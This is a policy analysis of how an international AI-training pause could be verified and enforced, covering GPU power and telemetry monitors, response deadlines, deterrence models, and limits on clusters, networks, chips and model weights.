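Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second of measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Five-second recordings worked almost as well as 30-second ones, so Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor could raise an alert within 15 seconds. When they tested the software on a type of GPU that was not in its training data, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent on ordinary work. Their largest experiments used eight GPUs.

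The operator's own software normally reports these measurements, so the result holds only if the operator can't alter them. Preventing that would require the tamper-resistant equipment that does not yet exist. The problem is smaller for a cloud company checking on its customers, because the company controls the machines.

The 98.2 percent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the software wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of recordings that contained no training. If that rate applied to a site with 100,000 chips serving customers, about 3,000 of them would be wrongly flagged at any moment. A large training run would use most of the site's chips, so the verifier could wait until far more chips than usual were flagged at once. This would work less well if false alerts also came in groups, as they might when thousands of chips serve the same unusual model.

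In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier first records what the declared work looks like in the chip's supply current, then raises an alarm whenever the chip does anything else. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and served a model for less than half an hour, so the data are compatible with up to six false alarms an hour during normal service.

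The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately. A more dangerous mistake was to include idle time in the recordings that set the alarm threshold but not in those that defined normal work. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and never raised an alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with real training. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record each one, and probably record it again after each major update.

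### Innocent loads and permitted training

A power meter can mistake other work for training if it has a similar regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated non-training loads, including a scientific program with a similar cycle, a regular stream of customer requests and the oscillation of a chip's own power controls. Software that combined several tests of the power data classified each of the five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. Some ordinary AI work, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, may look similar. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of known interference from their instruments, and a verifier could compile a similar list for each site.

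Permitted training creates a harder problem. A meter would also detect the fine-tuning that the draft treaty permits, so an alarm could be correct even though the operator has done nothing wrong. The length of the signal helps somewhat in telling permitted training from prohibited training. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform the FLOP for the largest permitted job in 42 minutes, so a strong training signal that lasts all day would be hard to explain as one such job. A weaker signal might come from a small job on a few chips, or from several permitted jobs in a row.

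In their study of hidden compute, Kimpson and colleagues found that total energy use sets only a weak limit on how much training could have taken place. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation for the same kind of declared work varied by a factor of two, so the same meter reading could correspond to one amount of work or to twice that amount. In the worst case, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster with less precise numbers.

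Rerunning the declared work could reduce this to 34 percent, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power could reduce it to 5.9 percent. Both figures are for single chips and require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure reliably. If 5.9 percent held for a site with one million H100-equivalents, the unexplained capacity could perform 10^24 FLOP in about five hours but would need 99 days for 5 × 10^26. Energy accounting could therefore help enforce a high limit on training runs but would be nearly useless for enforcing a low one.

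Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the evidence, because none of the four detection experiments included it. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task, and the chips update the weights only between rounds of attempts. If a round lasts minutes or hours, a detector that looks for a cycle of about a second could at best catch the updates. A site that only generated attempts and sent them elsewhere for the updates might show no sign of training.

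A run that starts from scratch would still include a long stage of ordinary training, which the sensors could detect. An operator who starts from existing weights could skip most of that stage. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreements may eventually have to focus on inference and on training that follows the initial run. Job records would probably be more useful than power meters for monitoring these later activities, because the verifier could ask where the generated text went and the operator would have to explain any that no customer requested.

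### From an alarm to proof

An alarm from that monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The cause might be an unregistered software update or a clerical error. An alarm also doesn't show that anyone produced a new model, because the monitor went off just as readily when the chip ran training steps and discarded the results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's term for an irregularity that calls for investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

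After an alarm, the verifier would probably ask for the site's job records and compare them with the meter readings. It could then rerun samples of the declared work, send inspectors to the machines and interview staff. With guaranteed access, checking the records might take hours and the other steps several days, though these are guesses. D ends with the alarm, so this work would use up part of R, the time left for governments to respond.

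Nuclear work can leave traces that survive months of delay, as it did in Tehran in 2003, but an AI operator can delete model weights and logs in minutes, and the chips look the same afterwards. The verifier would therefore need to store its own evidence as it went along. Meter recordings kept outside the operator's control could show that something happened on a particular day, but probably not what the model could do.

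Governments also have to persuade each other. Baker and colleagues note that third countries find it hard to check claims from national intelligence agencies. Readings from a meter that both sides had inspected and approved would be harder to dismiss, provided the method had a known error rate at real sites.

An operator with something to hide would have reason to dispute the alarm and delay access. The largest clusters could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's during a delay of 24 days, the length of the JCPOA's access procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Governments could then act on the refusal without first proving what the chips had been doing.

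## How soon a violation would have to be detected

An alarm within a day would be fast compared with the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Whether it is fast enough for an AI agreement depends on how long the forbidden run lasts and how quickly other states can act. The response time R has three parts: assessing the evidence, deciding what to do, and waiting for the response to take effect. The condition D + R < T therefore becomes

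$$D < T - (R_{\text{assess}} + R_{\text{decide}} + R_{\text{act}})$$

The right-hand side is the detection deadline. If it is zero or less, even immediate detection would be too late, and other states would have to prevent the violation instead of responding to it. According to Gan, a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty, similarly separated collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and taking countermeasures in time.

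Breakout time includes preparation, but an operator can do much of that out of sight. The sensors at a declared cluster are meant to detect training, not preparation. A cautious verifier would therefore count only the time the training run takes.

### How long each response takes

The parties can respond to a violation fastest if they have installed the means to do so in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals under which countries would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The paper's own analysis assumes that countries won't have this power, and that a violator would mainly suffer damage to its reputation.

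If a company broke the rules against its government's wishes, the government could cut the site's power within hours. If the government had ordered the run itself, other states would have to interfere from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage of the training run, then moves to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that rivals can already do most of this, and that the threat alone should deter a bid for dominance.

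Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the operator might blame covert sabotage on bad luck, but the saboteurs would also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Missile strikes are more certain to stop the site. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles, and that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long. Deciding to strike would be hard, though, because the most likely targets are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

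A country could also restart its own paused programme. This limits the violator's advantage but doesn't stop the forbidden run. It also ends the pause, so both countries go back to racing.

The table gives the time between a decision and its effect. Most of the times are estimates, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't give times for the steps on their ladder. The figure for sanctions comes from Senator Menendez in the Iran debate, and the two months for a restart is the longest delay that Gan tests.

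| Response | Time to take effect | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a shared key | Minutes to hours | Keys built into each side's sites |
| Power cut by the site's own government | Hours | A government willing to enforce the rules |
| Cyberattack on cooling or power | Hours to days | Access to the systems, probably gained months earlier |
| Missile strike | Days to weeks | Forces in range and acceptance of the risk of war |
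| Restarting a rival programme | Days to 2 months, then the training itself | Chips, code and staff kept ready |
| New sanctions | 6 months or more | A coalition that agrees on them |

Assessing a suspected violation and deciding how to respond take additional time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls for "secondary verification", meaning slower and more reliable checks that follow a first alarm, such as reading logs or sending inspectors. It leaves open how governments should respond to a suspected violation and how many false alarms they should tolerate. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the response would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which are among the slowest measures, and escalate from there.

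### Three runs and their deadlines

Consider three forbidden runs. One is a 10^24 FLOP run that takes 28 hours, the central estimate for a large cluster. The others both repeat Grok 4's training, in 15 days on a million H100-equivalents or in 146 days on 100,000. The table subtracts four response times from each:

- **Shared key:** one hour, because the parties agreed in advance to shut down first and investigate afterwards.
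- **Prepared response:** one week, with two days to check the evidence, two to decide and three for a cyberattack or power cut.
- **Missile strike:** six weeks, with one to check the evidence, two to decide and three to carry it out.
- **Sanctions:** six and a half months, with two weeks for an international board to act and six months for the sanctions to become enforceable.

| Response | 28-hour run | 15-day run | 146-day run |
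|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 27 hours | Almost 15 days | Almost 146 days |
| Prepared response | Too late | 8 days | 139 days |
| Missile strike | Too late | Too late | 104 days |
| Sanctions | Too late | Too late | Too late |

For the five-month run, an alarm within a day would come much sooner than governments need. Even monthly inspections would leave time for any of these responses except sanctions, which could deter such a run but not stop it. For the two-week run, an alarm within a day is enough only if governments have already prepared a response that they can complete before the run ends. The six-week strike would come four weeks after the model was finished.

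If an alarm came a day into the 28-hour run, only four hours would remain, and only a shutdown that needs no political decision would be fast enough. In the best case for the operator, the run could finish in six hours, before many of the alarms. Fine-tuning a frontier model might take only a few hours on the largest sites, which raises the same problem for more capable models. The only dependable way to stop runs this short is to prevent them, for example by making sure that no single site can do the training.

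A large run also passes a low FLOP limit almost immediately. The 15-day run would exceed 10^24 FLOP within its first hour. The violation is then legally complete, but the model still needs two more weeks of training, which is the time available to respond.

### Stopping a run halfway

These deadlines are too generous in one respect. Operators save copies of the weights during training, and a model's abilities rise roughly with the logarithm of its training compute. If other states stop a run halfway, the operator keeps a model that is only somewhat less capable than the planned one, and can resume training it elsewhere.

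A stricter aim is to stop the run before it has used some fraction f of its planned compute:

$$D < fT - R$$

If f is one tenth, the 15-day run has to stop within 36 hours. An alarm after 24 hours would leave 12 hours to respond, so the response would again have to use a shared key or something equally fast. The 146-day run has to stop within about two weeks, so the one-week prepared response would still work if the alarm came in the first seven days. The 28-hour run has to stop in under three hours.

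### The price of an automatic shutdown

Fast runs are therefore a reason to shut a site down as soon as it is flagged and investigate afterwards. The drawback is that false alarms would close compliant sites. In simulations, the power-meter procedure wrongly flagged a compliant site about once in 1,000 days. If each false alarm closed the site for a day, the operator would lose 0.1 percent of its output. For Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents for $1.25 billion a month, that loss would be worth about $15 million a year.

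That is a small burden, but permitted fine-tuning would trigger more alarms. Whoever holds a shared key could also threaten to shut down a rival's commercial AI services in an unrelated dispute, so governments may refuse to share keys even if the sensors work perfectly. Closing a site over a false alarm is still less dangerous than a missile strike, because the site can reopen the next day, whereas the strike could start a war.

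### How much detection deters cheating

The deadlines show when other states could stop a run. Gan models how likely detection has to be to deter a government from cheating. The model covers two countries that have paused development, a leader and a follower six months behind.

**Catch-up time.** The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by copying ideas from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stands still and the gap is G, the follower catches up in

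$$T_{\text{catch}} = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

Suppose copying closes 13.4 percent of the gap each month and at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research. Catching up then takes ln(5)/0.134 ≈ 12 months, although the follower started only six months behind. This simple version holds the follower's research speed constant, whereas in the full model it rises as the follower's AI and computing capacity improve.

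Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips for closing the same gap. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Gan subtracts the time the leader needs to restart its own programme and calls the result, w, the response window. Because w already excludes the restart time, it corresponds to the deadline for detecting a violation. The main example assumes an instant restart, so w equals the catch-up time.

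A country has four possible payoffs, depending on whether it and the other country each pause or advance. In the example, surviving is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally unless one gets away with a breakout. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

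| Payoff | What happens | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_c, cooperation | Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| V_b, breakout | The country advances and the rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| V_r, race | Both countries advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| V_s, standing still | The country pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

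**The gamble.** Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

$$e^{-mw}V_b + (1-e^{-mw})V_r \le V_c$$

which rearranges to

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{V_b-V_r}{V_c-V_r}$$

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, so the average wait for a finding can be at most 31 months.

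Each country pays 27m for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. As the window shrinks, the required rate rises, and so does the cost.

| Month of the pause | Window, months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
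| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

At month 18.9 of the pause, the window is 6.9 months and the cost reaches 1.5. After that, both countries would rather race than accept the cost of enough monitoring, even though the follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario lasts five years.

### Why 32 percent can be enough

With a 12-month window and 0.032 findings a month, the chance of detecting a violation in time is only 32 percent. That is enough to deter a country because detection lowers its payoff by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0, while a successful breakout raises it by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2. The expected loss equals the expected gain when the chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

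The same figure means that if a country cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government might do so because it values control more than its rival assumes, or because it underestimates the monitoring. To keep the chance of success below some level β, the rate has to satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{w}$$

Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent over a 12-month window requires 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. The most monitoring that both would accept at the start of the pause gives a 49 percent chance of timely detection. In this example, the countries would accept enough monitoring to discourage a breakout but not enough to reliably stop one, which is a serious weakness if a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

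### Testing the assumptions

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and doesn't estimate them from data, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The next table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes. The row on the value of control comes from recalculating the payoffs with the formulas above, and the other rows are Gan's results.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
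| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the model's range |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4 | About 11 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
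| The countries are equal and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If strategic control is worth only 2, a government gains no more from a breakout than from cooperation, so no deterrent is needed. The same is true if the government thinks its own secret advance carries at least a 34 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20 percent in the example. Persuading governments that a breakout endangers the country that attempts it could therefore do as much to prevent one as better monitoring would.

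More extreme risks can also undermine the agreement. In the scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

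The assumptions about growth and distance are better supported. Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, close to the six months in the model. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, close to the model's six. The twelve-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the result depends heavily on it. If the follower relied less on copying and more on its own research, it would catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 2.5.

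The model also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. Even if the leader didn't react and restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The deadline for detection therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

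Two of the assumptions are hard to reconcile. The cheating follower works at full speed, yet deterrence allows an average of 31 months before anyone notices. A full-speed programme would probably need declared clusters, where power meters might reveal a hidden training run within a day. A programme small enough to stay hidden would have fewer chips and take longer to catch up. The date of 18.9 months is therefore probably too pessimistic for cheating at declared sites. It is more relevant to work that the sensors can't identify, such as research that relies mostly on inference.

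### Proposed targets for AI

Nobody has yet negotiated a target breakout time for AI, but a few authors have suggested how much warning countries would need. Finke recommends that any country leaving an agreement give four months' notice. He considers a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members who learned of the project at the start could withdraw in time to stay ahead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

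Four months is a sensible minimum for that case, but not for a violation by a member that already has a data centre. That member could convert a site built for training and finish a large run before the notice period ended. The notice period also protects only against countries that follow the withdrawal rules.

A more ambitious proposal, modeled on the Iran deal, appeared in September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between the US and Chinese presidents. It recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. The deal would prohibit AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Negotiators would set the limit on permitted models far enough below that level that a skilled, well-funded team would need that long to reach it.

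The proposal sets such a long period mainly because the actual time is uncertain. It aims to be confident of at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react. A three-year target might turn out to give only one year in practice, and a one-year target only four months. Better models also speed up research, so the last part of the way to the dangerous level could take much less time than the first. A limit at 80 percent of that level might therefore look safe and still leave too little time.

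Negotiators could trade one restriction against another, as they did with centrifuges and uranium stocks in the Iran deal. A deal that allowed a more capable model might give the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and twice as many chips. Negotiators could also tighten the limits if someone published a better training method.

This is a better way to choose a limit than freezing whatever models exist, because it starts from how much time governments need. However, the target may already be out of reach without deleting existing models. The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and therefore favours destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. It puts the best models with published weights six to eight months behind the frontier. Even if every company deleted all models better than those, a team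 working at today's pace would need only about 18 to 32 months to reach fully self-improving AI. The lower part of that range is less than two years, so the agreement would also have to limit chips or research.

Another problem, as with any limit based on a dangerous capability, is that nobody can calculate the remaining work W. Two governments could therefore accept the same three-year target but disagree about which models it permits. Scher and colleagues set no target time. They acknowledge that, as long as AI chips exist, breakout could be too fast for others to stop, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

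## What could lengthen an AI breakout, and how hidden chips limit the gain

The Iran deal lengthened breakout time by taking centrifuges out of service and capping the uranium stock. An AI agreement could likewise lower the rate r at which a declared site can train, or raise the remaining work W by depriving the operator of existing model weights. But a limit gains no more time than the operator needs to undo it, as critics of the Iran deal pointed out about the stored centrifuges. The operator can train within the limit, or remove the limit and then train at full speed, and will choose whichever is faster:

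$$T = \min(t_{\text{limited}},\; U + t_{\text{full}})$$

Here U is the time needed to undo the limit. The table applies five possible limits to a site with a million H100-equivalents, which could otherwise repeat Grok 4's training in about 15 days. The undo times are estimates.

| Limit | Run time while the limit holds | Time to undo it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sites of 100,000 | 146 days | Weeks to months | No rule requires it |
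| Slow links between servers | 10 months or more | Minutes for a software cap, 2–8 months if the site has no fast network | Small prototypes |
| Nine-tenths of the chips off, under seal | 146 days | Hours to days | Only at nuclear sites |
| Permission to run, renewed weekly | The run stops after 7 days | Unknown | Not in a form that would resist a state |
| Destruction of existing weights | 15 days from scratch, against 3.5 hours for fine-tuning | Minutes if a copy survives | Nobody can verify it |

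### Smaller clusters

Splitting large sites is the simplest way to lengthen a breakout, because a training run takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips. Most customers would hardly notice, because each copy of a model can answer questions without exchanging data with the other copies. They would pay somewhat more, since ten sites need more buildings, staff and inspectors than one. Researchers who use large clusters for permitted work, such as weather simulation, would lose more.

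The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do the opposite, moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger secured facilities, because a few big sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Splitting sites lengthens T, but merging them shortens D and R. For a run that takes weeks, a quick and reliable shutdown is probably more useful than lengthening the run by spreading it across many sites that inspectors struggle to cover.

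An operator could undo a split by laying cables between nearby sites or moving the chips into one building. The draft requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer of chips, so moving them without approval would itself be a violation.

An agreement could also limit the total number of chips. The draft lets its governing council cap annual production, so that no country can stockpile enough chips for a fast breakout after withdrawing. A withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large clusters during that time. The most drastic option is to destroy all AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this option because it would also end existing AI services, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips instead.

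### Slower links between chips

Training needs far more traffic between servers than inference does, so a cap on that traffic could block large training runs without disrupting service to customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a researcher at MIRI, tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit link.

They trained two small language models across both servers as the forbidden training, and had models write text, draw images and make short videos as the permitted use. They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains on its own and only occasionally combines its results with the other's, in this case every 500 steps.

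| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo training | Near zero, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 kB per second |
| Image generation | Bursts of up to 700 kB per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second. All the permitted work stayed below this limit once the models had loaded. DiLoCo's bursts far exceeded it, even though DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

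That saving matters if the limit is a hard cap and not just an alarm. Ordinary training used about 2,000 times the permitted rate, so the cap would slow it by about that factor. DiLoCo needs a hundredth of the data, so the cap would slow it only about 20-fold, and a 15-day run would take ten months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would slow training roughly 100-fold, in which case the same run would take about four years. Neither figure is reliable for a frontier model, because the amount of data per exchange and the time between exchanges both grow with the model. Better methods of distributed training would also reduce the gain.

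The cap would apply between groups of chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, so a large model could keep the fast links it needs within its group. Image generation came close to the cap at only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service would need a higher cap. The verifier would also have to allow exceptions for loading models, because a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to load at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check that the model is permitted.

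Engineers could install a software cap in a few person-weeks, but the operator could fake its readings or remove it in minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable". They also cite a prototype by Amodo that limits traffic with separate network processors. Removing the fast switches and cables would be much stronger, since replacing them might take two to eight months. Of the limits in the table whose undo time can be estimated, this one would add the most time.

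The test used only four chips and small models. It also left out reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, and fine-tuning methods that change only a small share of the weights. A network cap might not slow either much.

### Seals and renewable permission

Under the draft treaty, if the verifier can't tell what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Seals and cameras for this purpose are mature technology. Scher and colleagues cite an IAEA count of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities.

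Switching off nine-tenths of a million-chip site would leave about $28 billion of hardware idle, at the draft's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per chip, and customers would lose most of the site's service. This would add little breakout time, because staff could break the seals and restart the chips within hours or days. The seals are more useful as an alarm. Permitted work can look like training on a power meter, but breaking the seals on 900,000 chips would not happen by accident. Storing the chips in another country would add more time, and Scher and colleagues mention this as an option for key AI infrastructure.

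Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they receive a new digital licence every week, say, which other countries could refuse to renew. This resembles the shared keys that some proposals would give to rival countries, except that nobody has to decide to shut the site down. An operator who started a forbidden run just after a renewal would have seven days. On a million H100-equivalents, that allows about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Grok 4. With daily renewal, the operator could complete only 7 percent of Grok 4's training. But even one day might be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

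If a licence renewal came late or was refused, users would lose every service on those chips. The time to undo the limit depends on how long the operator needs to break the chip's security, which nobody can estimate for a mechanism that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that would resist a competent state, and think retrofitting existing chips would take another one or two years. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found licences of this kind in three and kill switches in four.

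### Custody or destruction of weights

Taking away existing model weights would lengthen an AI breakout, much as shipping out uranium lengthens a nuclear one. It would add the most time if the operator planned to fine-tune those weights, because they could have finished in hours but would first have to repeat the whole 15-day training run.

Destroying a model stops customers from using it, and fails if a single copy survives. Keeping the weights in custody on guarded servers would let customers continue to use the model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes this approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's data centres have outside connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices.

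That would be hard to combine with ordinary commercial service. Outgoing traffic would have to stay below 1.6 kB per second for a terabyte of weights to take 20 years to leave. The two-server test used about 10 kB per second between the servers just to generate text. The limit of 1 MB per second that blocks training would let a terabyte out in under 12 days. Larger models would take proportionally longer, but a big site also sends far more text to its customers.

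A verifier could instead check the data that leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The devices would compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passes, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it in a facility designed to protect trade secrets. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already uses a simpler control, a limit on outgoing bandwidth, to protect its weights from thieves, but the owner of a site could switch such a limit off.

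Custody could work for models that a company trains after an agreement starts, but not for weights that developers have already published.

### Sixteen chips, five years

At 40 percent utilisation, an unmonitored site with 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft treaty allows, would reach the 10^24 FLOP ban after

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

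Scher and colleagues arrive at two years by making more optimistic assumptions about speed. They estimate that the chips last only a few years, so either way the run would take up much or all of the chips' working life.

The limit protects much less against an operator with many such sites. If linking them didn't reduce efficiency, 60 sites with about $30 million of chips could finish the same run in a month. Repeating Grok 4's training in a year would take 2,500 sites and $1.25 billion of chips. The draft already forbids such joint training, but each site would look legal on its own.

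In April 2026 MIRI tightened the definition in the draft, which now also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) prompted the change by simulating training over ordinary internet connections, extrapolating from smaller published experiments. The new rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI estimates that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a frontier-scale run could stay secret, but a run of 10^24 FLOP needs far fewer people.

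### Why limits on declared sites favour hidden ones

A state that wants to cheat can use either its declared clusters or hidden ones. At a declared site with a million H100-equivalents and no limits, it could repeat Grok 4's training in 15 days, but sensors would probably raise an alarm within a day. A hidden site with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months but might never set off an alarm. If an agreement lengthens the declared run to ten months, the declared site loses its only advantage, which is speed. Secret enrichment plants limited the value of Iran's one-year breakout time in the same way.

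Limits on declared sites still help, because they force a cheating state to obtain and hide tens of thousands of chips first. But once the declared route is slower than the hidden one, slowing it further does not increase the state's minimum breakout time.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study divides enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as dangerous training needs less compute, the search for hidden chips fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Monitored sites stay manageable because inspectors can cut the power if all else fails. Tracking new chips also stays manageable because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

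The next table shows what hidden sites of different sizes could do and what might reveal them if nobody disguised them. The run times assume 40 percent utilisation, and the shortest would be longer in practice because training steps must run in sequence.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.0 years | 2,500 years | Almost none |
| 100 | 9.6 months | 400 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
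| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4.0 years | Unusually large cooling plant, about 10 MW of power |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days | Power supply on the scale of heavy industry |

A limit on training compute near the amount used for Grok 4 is therefore much easier to enforce against hidden sites than a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run as large as Grok 4's needs either many years or a site that satellites can probably see, while a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a month at a site that looks like any other mid-sized building.

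### What searchers could find

The satellite evidence comes from one public study, which trained software to recognise data centres in images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed every site below that, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW site could now hold more H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may do better than this study, but its results hold only if nobody tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

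Sales records are more useful for estimating how many chips are missing than for locating them. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had identified the sites of only 15 percent. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That figure is an upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster and doesn't show that one exists.

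Smuggling makes China's total computing capacity especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates that put the total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but is confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten. If China declared 2 million H100-equivalents under an agreement, other governments would have no reliable figure to compare that with, which is the same problem inspectors in Iran have with centrifuges.

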